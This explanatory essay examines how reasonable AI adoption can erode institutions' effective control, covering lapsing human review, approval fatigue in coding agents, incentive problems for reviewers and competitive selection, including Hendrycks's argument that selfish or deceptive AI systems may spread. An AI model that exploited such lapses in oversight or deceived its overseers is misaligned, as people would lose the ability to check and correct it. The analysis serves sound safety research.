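# How reasonable AI adoption can move control of institutions away from human judgment

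## What does it mean to lose control when nobody takes it?

Researchers who study AI risks use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer steer, correct or stop AI systems. Most of this research concerns systems that evade or resist human control. A smaller part concerns a slower process, in which hospitals, courts, laboratories and firms hand over one task after another to AI, usually for good reasons, until the people in charge can no longer judge what the systems do. In this account, no person seizes power and no AI system plans the outcome.

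A hypothetical clinic shows how this might happen. An AI system reads each patient's record and drafts a decision, such as a prescription or a referral, which a doctor reads and signs. In the first year, she rewrites several drafts a week. As the system improves and her patient list grows, she rewrites fewer. Some years later, she signs every draft unchanged and could not spot a wrong one if a colleague slipped it into the pile.

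The doctor still has formal authority, the recognised right to make or approve a decision, because the pharmacy dispenses nothing without her signature. She has lost much of her effective control, which is the practical ability to understand a decision, change it, and stop using the system that produced it. Understanding a decision means that she can explain why the patient should get this drug rather than another, and can recognise a draft that does not fit. Changing it takes time and standing as well as knowledge. A doctor who sees the mistake but needs ten minutes to correct it in a six-minute appointment will probably sign. The ability to stop using the system belongs to the clinic more than to her, and the clinic has it if the manager can switch the system off and the staff can still treat patients properly the next day. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a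 large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines control similarly, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways.

An example with invented figures shows why the clinic might not notice the change. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are wrong, and *d* the share of those that the doctor catches. If she never makes a correct draft wrong, the share of patients who get a wrong decision is *p*(1 − *d*). Suppose that at first 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong and she catches 16, so 4 errors reach patients. Later only 3 drafts in 1,000 are wrong and she catches none, so 3 errors reach patients. Care has improved, but *d* has fallen from 0.8 to zero, and her signature no longer affects anyone's treatment. The loss matters once *p* rises again, perhaps after a faulty update or when an unfamiliar disease appears, because the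 clinic was counting on her to notice the errors.

The general argument uses four more terms. Delegation means letting an AI system make a judgment, or propose one that people normally accept. By this definition, the clinic has delegated its decisions even though a doctor signs them all. Selection pressure is the tendency of institutions or practices with a competitive advantage to survive, grow or be copied. Dependence means that an institution cannot do its work acceptably without the AI system. Lock-in means that leaving a system would be more expensive or disruptive than keeping it, even if another choice would have been better at the start. Lock-in can occur without dependence: a clinic whose staff could still do everything by hand may have signed a contract it cannot afford to cancel.

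### The argument in four steps

1. Each adoption is reasonable. An institution delegates a task because the system does it faster, more cheaply or better, and the person who decides can defend the choice on what they know at the time. For this to hold, the gains must be real, or at least look real to a careful buyer. The cost to later control must also be small, distant or somebody else's problem, since otherwise a careful buyer would have counted it. Nobody has to be lazy or gullible.

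2. Competition spreads the practice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that cede more decisions to AI. This requires that delegation improve whatever customers, funders or governments reward, and that no law, professional norm or taste for human work shelter the institutions that delegate less. The fit is easiest to see in a market. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* has the example of a hammer manufacturer who would rather keep his workers, but whose rival buys robots and whose customers want the cheapest hammer. Courts do not go bankrupt in this way, so selection pressure on them would have to work through budgets, backlogs and imitation.

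3. The means of doing without the system decay. Experienced staff lose practice, newcomers never learn the work, and the institution gives up the posts and procedures that the older way of working required. For this to hold, skills must fade faster than the institution rehearses them, and rebuilding them must take longer than an emergency allows. A clinic that could hire competent replacements within a week would have little to fear. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decay can begin before the system arrives, because people who expect a machine to take over a task have less reason to spend years learning it.

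4. The losses connect across institutions. A court that hears a negligence claim against the clinic needs an expert witness who can judge the treatment unaided, and that witness must have trained somewhere. The claim requires institutions to serve as one another's checks and reserves, and to lose their abilities at around the same time. If the losses are scattered, the institutions that still have the skill can help the others recover it. If they are not, the result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state until they can no longer steer these systems.

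Together, the four claims imply that people throughout society may keep the right to decide but lose the ability to use it. Some of this could happen even if not all four claims are true. A single clinic can lose effective control through reasonable adoption and the decay of skill, even without competitors. Competition would make the clinic's situation common, and the links between institutions would make it hard to repair from outside. The argument depends most on the decay of skill, because an institution that can resume making its own decisions at any time has delegated them without losing control of them.

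### Passive and active loss

Passive loss of control occurs when people lose effective control because they stop exercising it. This definition closely follows the wording of *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering methods to AI. Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down.

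The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes two routes to passive loss of control. In the first, people delegate important decisions to systems whose output is too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In the second, people could still oversee the system but stop because they trust it strongly and nobody requires them to check. The clinic began on the second route, and requiring the doctor to decide some cases before seeing the draft might have kept her from going further. Such a rule would do little where a system makes thousands of decisions a second. The report links this concern to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. It also names competitive pressure as a reason for companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

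The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes passive loss of control as the broad adoption of AI systems undermining human control through over-reliance on them, for decisions or for other important functions of society. This shifts the emphasis of the 2025 definition from the individual overseer to the spread of the technology. The general definition of loss of control also changed, from there being "no clear path to regaining control" to regaining control being "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer phrase suits the passive case better, because a society that depended on AI might know how to regain control but find the consequences of doing so unbearable, which is lock-in on a large scale.

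Both editions reserve the term for systems that operate outside *anyone's* control, so it does not apply to the clinic. The clinic's doctor cannot judge the drafts, but the system's supplier or a teaching hospital in the next city may be able to. The clinic has lost effective control only locally. Whether local losses can add up to the condition the reports define depends on how institutions are connected, which an example of a single clinic cannot show.

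Researchers distinguish passive from active loss of control but have mostly studied the active kind. The 2025 edition lists passive loss among its evidence gaps, calling it the subject of "particularly limited study". The 2026 edition mentions it in a footnote to a section on active loss, with some related evidence in a separate section on human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passively ceding control and active undermining in its definition, but the research it describes on assessing the risk is largely about what AI systems can do to undermine control and how often they do it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recognises passive loss but covers only active loss that nobody intended. The shortage of direct evidence on passive loss therefore partly reflects what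 researchers have studied, and it is weak evidence that the problem is small.

### Why no hostile system is needed

The 2026 edition of the report lists three conditions for active loss of control: the system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. The argument about institutions requires only that the system be good enough, often enough, that people accept its output. The system doesn't need goals of its own or the ability to deceive.

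The clinic would lose control even if its system were perfectly honest, reported its uncertainty, obeyed every instruction and shut down on request. The doctor would still lose practice, the clinic would still stop hiring people who can work without the system, and shutting it down would still become too disruptive to request. Good behaviour may even speed up the process, since people have fewer reasons to check a system that never misleads them. Methods that look for an adversary can therefore miss it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and prefers the term "risk modelling" to "threat modelling" because some AI risks involve no clear threat actor.

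None of this makes active loss less likely. The two kinds of loss could also combine, because an institution that can neither judge a system nor manage without it would struggle to respond if that system began to misbehave.

A more serious difficulty is working out what people need to control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, which supports the argument. But people can also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI, which counts against it. Patients have similarly always relied on doctors whose reasoning they could not follow. If the clinic's goal is that its patients recover, and more of them do, it may have gained control by giving up the drafting.

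Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels, and that one group may have it where another has lost it. The doctor may have lost control of individual prescriptions while the clinic still controls the quality of its care. For that, the clinic needs a way to learn how patients fare that doesn't depend on the same system, such as an audit of outcomes by people who can still recognise bad treatment. It must also be able to act on bad results. The disagreement is therefore about whether control at the higher level can survive the loss of skill at the lower level. It can when a patient relies on a human specialist, because other specialists can say if the first one is wrong. The pessimistic argument holds only if that reserve of independent judgment shrinks as well.

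### Early statements of the worry

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily users credited it with empathy. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) compared two kinds of software. The mathematics program Mathlab was based on an explicit mathematical theory, so users who doubted a result could dispute the theory, unless the result came from a programming error. But managers, governments and armed forces also relied on huge patchworks of programming techniques that rested on no theory anyone could explain. These users had already lost the ability to understand their software, decades before this became a common complaint about machine learning.

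In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that once an organisation has built a computer thoroughly enough into its structure, nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole (quoted at length in Carr's *Eliza's World*, 2008). He conceded that this was "virtually a tautology", but used it to remind people that bringing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment. He also claimed that post-war society could have survived without the computer, and came to need it because American government and business embraced it so eagerly and rebuilt themselves around it.

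In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner studied the wider tradition of thought that technology has slipped out of human control. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a clinic's managers might come to define good care as whatever the system can record and draft.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a much larger audience with an essay in Wired (2000). He quoted a passage suggesting that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they had "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions", without humanity voluntarily handing over power or machines seizing it. Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with home-made bombs, wrote the passage. Joy condemned the crimes but thought that the reasoning deserved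 an answer. The passage describes passive loss of control compactly, but it is conjecture and doesn't estimate how far or how fast the drift would go.

The best reply to this tradition came from Kevin Kelly, a writer and editor at *Wired*, who was responding to Carr's essay. Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage, and it still read as true. Printing became indispensable and irreversible, and it displaced older habits of memory and speech. Kelly thought people were better off for it, so the same features in computers are no reason for alarm by themselves. He is right about dependence and lock-in, which societies have often accepted and benefited from. The comparison is weaker for delegation, because a doctor who looks up a dose in a printed handbook still has to decide whether it suits her patient, while the clinic's system now drafts that decision for her.

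## Why do careful people hand decisions to AI and stop checking them?

When the clinic's doctor read every draft closely, each reading took time that she could have given to another patient, and it helped only if the draft was wrong and she noticed. As the drafts improve, a conscientious doctor might reasonably read them less closely, and a conscientious manager might tell the whole department to do the same.

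A simple inequality describes the choice. Let *e* be the AI system's error rate (the *p* of the clinic example), *L* the loss from each error that gets through, and *c* the cost of one review, while *d* is again the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Checking an output pays only if

*e* · *d* · *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors, each error costs $1,000, and each review costs $6 in working time. When the system errs in 2% of cases, a review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $12, twice what it costs. After an update cuts the error rate to 0.5%, a review prevents an average loss of only $3, so the institution loses an average of $3 on each one. Reviews break even at an error rate of 1%, so a manager who abolishes them below that rate is not being careless.

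How much work it takes to check an AI's output depends heavily on the task. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a doctor can check a suspicious spot on an image by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The amount of output matters too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, studied how its staff work with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimated that even non-technical employees would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Checking everything would therefore use up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

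Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. If a reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs, at a loss of *M* each time, the condition becomes

*e* · *d* · *L* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *M* > *c*

Suppose the reviewer also overturns one correct output in 200, and each of these false corrections loses $1,000. At an error rate of 2%, they cost $4.90 per case. That reduces the saving from review from $12 to $7.10, which still just covers the cost of the review. At an error rate of 0.5%, false corrections cost about $5 per case, while good corrections save only $3, so the institution would do better without the reviewer even if she were unpaid.

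But the institution needs to know *e*, and it usually learns it from reviews. If it stops checking when the error rate is 0.5%, it may not notice when the rate climbs back to 2%. A small random sample would keep the estimate current with far less reviewing. So although the inequality is a good argument against reviewing every output, it gives the institution little reason to stop reviewing entirely.

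### What a single adopter leaves out

An adopter that applies the inequality honestly will still count only the costs that it bears and can see. Some of the costs it leaves out are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one making the choice. If $600 of each $1,000 loss falls on patients who never complain or sue, the clinic's own *L* is $400. At an error rate of 2%, a review is then worth only $4.80 to the clinic, so it stops checking, even though the review is still worth $12 to the clinic and its patients together. Liability law can correct this if patients can discover the error and prove it.

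Rare disasters are harder to account for, even for an adopter who would bear the whole cost. Suppose one error in 10,000 costs $20 million and each of the others costs $1,000. The average loss per error is then about $3,000, and at an error rate of 0.5%, a review is worth $9, more than its $6 cost. But an institution that handles 10,000 cases a year at that rate makes 50 errors a year, so it would expect one such disaster every 200 years. If it estimates *L* from its own records, it will almost certainly get $1,000 and conclude that reviews waste money.

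Many institutions also use the same system, so they share its errors. A reviewer who reports a fault protects every other user, but her employer counts only the losses it avoids itself. Each institution would therefore prefer that the others do the checking. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because two institutions that compare results will see no discrepancy if both have the same mistake.

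An experiment by Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin suggests how competent professionals could come to share an AI agent's leaning. They gave 50 experienced data analysts an AI agent and asked them whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme. The analysts had to choose between two defensible methods at each of four points. The researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would argue for, and told it not to distort the data. The analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*; without its influence, the expected rate was 50%. When they had already stated a preference and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases.

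None of these analysts necessarily did anything wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that the researchers set up the agents to persuade, and that following a sound argument for a defensible method does not mean giving up one's judgment. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation, with 54% of analysts backing expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not. Normally, a colleague who had chosen differently would challenge one analyst's error. But if many research teams use models with the same preferences, individually defensible choices could push a whole field in one direction, a concern that Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports from the study.

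The inequality also leaves out the skill that checking preserves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this skill as something that people gain when they work on a case where the AI fails, and lose when they leave cases to the AI. If *k* is the rate of learning and *g* the rate of fading, the share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill constant is

*h* = *g* / (*k* · *e* + *g*)

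This share rises as the system's error rate falls, because people see fewer failures to learn from. If *k* is ten times *g*, an illustrative value, keeping the institution competent would require people to work on half of all cases at an error rate of 10%, 83% at 2% and 95% at 0.5%.

That result depends on people learning almost nothing from checking a correct output. *The Institutional Window* relaxes this assumption and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless a correct output teaches just as much as a failure. But the rise is much smaller if a correct output teaches half as much as a failure, when the same illustrative figures give a required share of 15% at an error rate of 10%, and 17% at 0.5%. Whether the effect matters in practice therefore depends on how much people learn from routine cases. Under either assumption, a manager who compares this month's errors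 with this month's wages will leave out the value of the skill, which appears only when the institution needs to work without the AI.

### Why attention gets more expensive

So far the reviewer has done her job, but her employer cannot easily tell whether she read an output carefully or only clicked "approve", since the result is nearly always the same. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, analysed this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the summary of their work in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

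*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets out a general version. A worker receives an AI output and chooses how much effort to spend on it. More effort makes her more likely to catch an error, but each additional bit of effort is harder for her than the last. The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and she misses it. The employer cannot pay for effort directly, so it pays for accuracy.

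The earlier figures show why this becomes expensive. Suppose careful reading takes effort that the reviewer values at $6 and catches 60% of errors, while approving everything takes no effort and catches none. The employer offers her a bonus for each final output that proves correct. At an error rate of 2%, careful reading raises her chance of the bonus by only 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $500 to make the effort worthwhile. At 0.5%, her chance rises by 0.3 points and the bonus must be at least $2,000. Almost every output is correct even without checking, so the employer would pay the bonus in almost every case, to prevent an average loss of $12 at the higher error rate or $3 at the lower one. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that whenever pay depends only on observed accuracy, the required bonus grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

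According to Wharton's summary, managers who understand that people check AI less carefully as it becomes more reliable may rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They may do this even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best result.

The paradox is a theoretical result about certain ways of paying people, and other arrangements can weaken it. A $500 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as strongly as the $500 bonus, and she would owe it in fewer than one case in 100. But the fine must also rise to $2,000 as the system improves, and few employees would accept that risk. The employer can do better by secretly inserting known errors into 5% of cases and paying $200 for each one caught. Careful reading then earns the reviewer $6 per case on average,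 however reliable the AI becomes. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real outputs and they resemble the errors that matter. Wharton's summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

Many reviewers also care about doing their job well, which reduces the bonus they need. But experiments suggest that neither conscience nor money reliably solves the problem. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people tended to accept AI recommendations when they had no reward for thinking, even where their own judgment would have been better. Bonuses for the cases where human judgment should help most raised the joint performance of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks and sometimes relied too little on an AI that was clearly better than they were. Incentives helped less in five experiments that Walter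 Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran with 3,132 people, according to TecnoAndroid. They gave participants deliberately wrong AI suggestions on hard questions and let them answer "I don't know". Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones barely reduced the drop.

An older experiment, which Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration*, tested the effect of the AI's reliability. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess job applicants. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker system, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice. Bastani and Cachon's theory predicts that people will reduce their effort in this way, but we can't tell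 from the experiment whether the recruiters were calculating their rewards or had simply stopped paying attention.

### When the reviewer adds nothing

An institution might still keep a human reviewer because it assumes two judgments are safer than one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested different ways of dividing classification tasks between people and an AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. Most of the benefit came from dividing the work this way, and showing people the predictions added a negligible amount.

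An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues pointed the same way. Fifty physicians diagnosed six written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and some with only conventional resources. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored 92%. Access to a system that was much better than the physicians made no measurable difference to their performance. The trial did not establish why, but they may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

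A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was stronger and better when the person was. This fits the extended inequality, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system has few errors to catch and many correct outputs they could wrongly change.

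Newer research has neither overturned this pattern nor repeated the GPT-4 trial on a large scale. Sánchez, whose search ran until August 2026, still treated that trial as the only randomised one of open-ended diagnosis. The search may have missed others because it excluded preprints and a single author chose the studies. Large trials in cancer screening did find benefits from AI, but they compared people who had AI support with people who did not, so they don't show whether the person improved on the AI alone. A physician with a good model isn't always safe either, since wrong advice misled even physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

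Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. In their model, the value of AI advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows, and people may combine the two badly. One such error is correlation neglect, or treating agreement as independent confirmation when both judgments rest on the same information. A doctor and an AI that have read the same mistaken test result will agree, and the doctor may become more confident for no good reason.

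Agarwal and colleagues' study recommends that institutions remove people from cases that the AI handles confidently. That may well be the most accurate arrangement today, but it leaves nobody to review the AI's confident mistakes, and people see only an unusual selection of cases. A careful manager could therefore give up human review because the evidence favours doing so, and not to save money.

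### Earned trust or lapsed attention?

Programmers provide some of the best records of how oversight changes with experience, because they adopted AI agents early and their tools log each approval. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

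Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company's internal data fit that interpretation. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions may therefore reflect fewer failures rather than less attention.

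The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears. Someone who has turned off permission requests can object only by interrupting, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Interruptions also don't always correct a mistake. In a large sample of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about a third of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many errors users failed to interrupt. Its data from other companies' software also suggest that people oversee less of the agent's work as tasks get harder. They were involved in 87% of its actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step becomes impractical.

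The evidence on code reviewers is similarly ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code for open-source projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had good reason to trust the AI would approve more of its code but inspect it just as closely.

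This argument is not convincing by itself. Under the checking inequality, reviewers have good reason to check less closely when they correctly believe that errors have become rarer, and they would also have less to comment on if the code were better. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that better code could explain the rise in approvals. To tell justified trust from inattention, researchers need to know whether reviewers still catch the errors that do occur.

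High approval rates don't show whether users have stopped checking an AI agent's actions. Users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which attributed this to "approval fatigue", and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But most commands are harmless, so even a fully attentive user might approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they were still thinking about what it did. They may have moved their attention to the decisions where it was most useful.

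Anthropic also tested this more directly. It recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a tester's *d* falls from 0.17 to 0.05, the value of each check falls from $3.40 to $1, assuming an error rate of 2% and a loss of $1,000 per error. Inattention therefore gives an institution another reason to stop checking.

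The test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers were not protecting their own work, and those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful to begin with. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support replacing the requests with an automated check. But earned trust does not easily explain why the testers refused only one dangerous command in seven, since anyone who read the command could see the danger. Lapsed attention is the better explanation when requests are frequent and nearly identical, though the rejected plans suggest that people can stay engaged when they face fewer, more substantial decisions.

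In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. If users were catching as few dangerous commands as the testers did, the human check had largely stopped working and the change was defensible.

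## Does competition favour institutions that rely less on human judgment?

Suppose two clinics in a town use the same AI system to write drafts. One pays its doctors to read every draft, and the other has stopped doing so. The second clinic can charge less or see more patients, so it may grow by taking patients from the first. If this happened in enough towns, most patients would end up at clinics where nobody reads the drafts, even if no clinic that valued careful reading gave it up.

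### Survival and imitation

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a market can spread a practice that nobody understands. He argued that a manager can't know in advance which action will be most profitable, because each has a range of possible outcomes. This challenged economists' usual assumption that firms choose whatever maximises their profit. Even so, firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so a badly run firm can survive if the others are worse.

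In one of his examples, wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he doesn't adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average surviving firm will use less labour relative to its capital. Similarly, human review could disappear from an industry even if every manager truthfully denied cutting it to save money.

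Practices also spread because firms copy what successful firms have in common, often without knowing which part of it caused the success. Alchian thought this was a natural response to uncertainty, and noted that it spares managers from making original decisions that would look inexcusable if they went wrong. A clinic that copies a successful competitor may therefore adopt its AI system and its lack of review along with its evening appointments, even if patients came for the evening appointments.

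An institution's success may also be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A long run of success therefore proves little unless we know how many players started.

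This is a particular problem when review mainly prevents rare disasters. An institution that can expect only one disaster in 200 years, like the one in the earlier example, saves money in almost every year after it drops review, even though it loses in the long run. If 1,000 such institutions drop review, about 950 of them will go ten years without a disaster, and competitors will see them as successes to copy. An insurer that covered all 1,000 would see about five disasters a year and could charge for the risk, so the market can correct the mistake, but only if somebody can see the results of the whole group.

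### Three conditions for selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems. The same conditions apply equally well to institutions that keep or drop human review.

First, institutions must vary in how much they review. Some hospitals might have a doctor read every draft, while others read a sample or none. A law requiring careful reading everywhere would remove this variation if inspectors could enforce it. So would a dominant supplier whose software gave every hospital the same procedure.

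Retention requires the practice to last and be passed on. Budgets, software settings and training carry it from one year to the next, and it spreads to other institutions when managers change jobs or a firm opens a new branch. If a firm drops human review in a busy spring and restores it in the autumn, very little of that change is passed on.

Finally, there must be differential success, meaning that institutions with less review grow faster, close less often or attract more imitators, partly because they have less review. Hendrycks includes this causal requirement when he states the conditions more precisely, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. If rich firms drop review first and would have grown faster anyway, their growth does not show whether review holds a firm back.

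To find out, we would need to compare firms that check their AI's output with firms that use AI without checking it. Most available evidence instead compares AI users with non-users, or the same people before and after they adopt AI. Even if AI users do better, those who check its output well could have a further advantage.

### How quickly an advantage spreads

Let *s* be the adopters' share of a market, and suppose they grow by a factor of 1 + *a* relative to everyone else each year. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, *s*/(1 − *s*), is then multiplied by 1 + *a* each year. When the adopters' share goes from 10% to 90%, this ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase. The number of years required is

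*t* = ln 81 / ln(1 + *a*)

This takes about 90 years if adopters grow 5% a year faster than others, and about 17 years if they grow 30% faster. Hardly any firm keeps the same advantage over its rivals for 90 years, so differences in growth act too slowly to spread a practice that helps only a little.

Imitation is much faster. Suppose adopters have no growth advantage, but one in five of the remaining non-adopters copies them each year. The adopters' share then rises from 10% to 90% in about 10 years. Adding the 5% growth advantage shortens this by only about a year. The result is the same if new firms without reviewers replace a fifth of the remaining non-adopters each year. New firms may find it easier to do without review, because they have no reviewers to dismiss and no customers used to the old service.

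Investors can further speed up the shift away from human judgment by funding firms they expect to win, which lets those firms expand before they make a profit. Regulators can speed it up by approving a product for use without a human reviewer, or slow it down by requiring one. Firms may also automate more than they would collectively choose because they fear losing to a rival.

A small advantage spreads quickly only if managers, founders, investors or regulators act on it. Their beliefs about AI may matter more in the first ten years than its actual effect on profits, and a practice could become standard before anyone knows whether it raises profits.

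### Selecting institutions and selecting AI systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects institutions that rely less on human judgment to have a large advantage. In his account, companies check AI outputs carefully at first, then stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct. Later they give the systems open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He expects companies and countries that resist to lose to those that don't. This is selection among institutions, and it could happen even if the AI systems themselves were passive.

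Hendrycks's second argument is about selection among the AI systems themselves. Systems differ, developers build new ones from successful old ones, and some spread further than others. He expects this to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, a company will more readily drop a system that is easy to switch off than one that is tightly integrated into its daily work. Similarly, a system instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to perform better.

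This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks applies it to a system that automates a task and leaves people without jobs, so it would cover the power loom too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. People can lose control in these ways, but the examples are poor evidence that AI systems will evolve to deceive people or seek power.

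The two kinds of selection also act on different things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the most important selection pressure on today's leading AI systems, because it repeatedly adjusts a model towards a chosen objective. Another pressure is that developers and users discard models that perform badly. Both select models, whereas competition between clinics selects clinics, and the two can have different results. A clinic might do very well with a perfectly obedient system while its doctors lose the ability to judge the drafts. A flattering system might spread among clinics that do badly, because the managers who buy it enjoy using it.

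The economist Tyler Cowen criticised the argument about AI systems in a blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted a model to include two simple ideas. The first was that people will, at least in the early days, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. Few people want a ruthless research assistant, so it isn't obvious that they would select a ruthless AI. The second was that people can set terms for AI systems, as employers do for workers, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

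An appendix to Hendrycks's paper answers the first point, though it doesn't mention Cowen. It argues that people who seem to be choosing freely are often choosing whatever keeps them competitive. If selecting against selfish traits makes one developer's systems perform worse, another developer will build systems that outcompete them. Selection may also come too late, after people have come to depend on a system. And since people can reward only what they notice, they may select systems that merely appear useful.

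The reply is right that competition limits what buyers can choose, but a company that needs to beat its rivals still has good reasons to avoid an AI system that deceives it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication, in which people deliberately breed animals for traits such as docility. They accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but they don't accept that it will favour selfishness, even in a ruthless market. Biologists and AI researchers have since disputed this view in a paper on "evolvable AI", and *What Does AI Want?* is Boudry's response.

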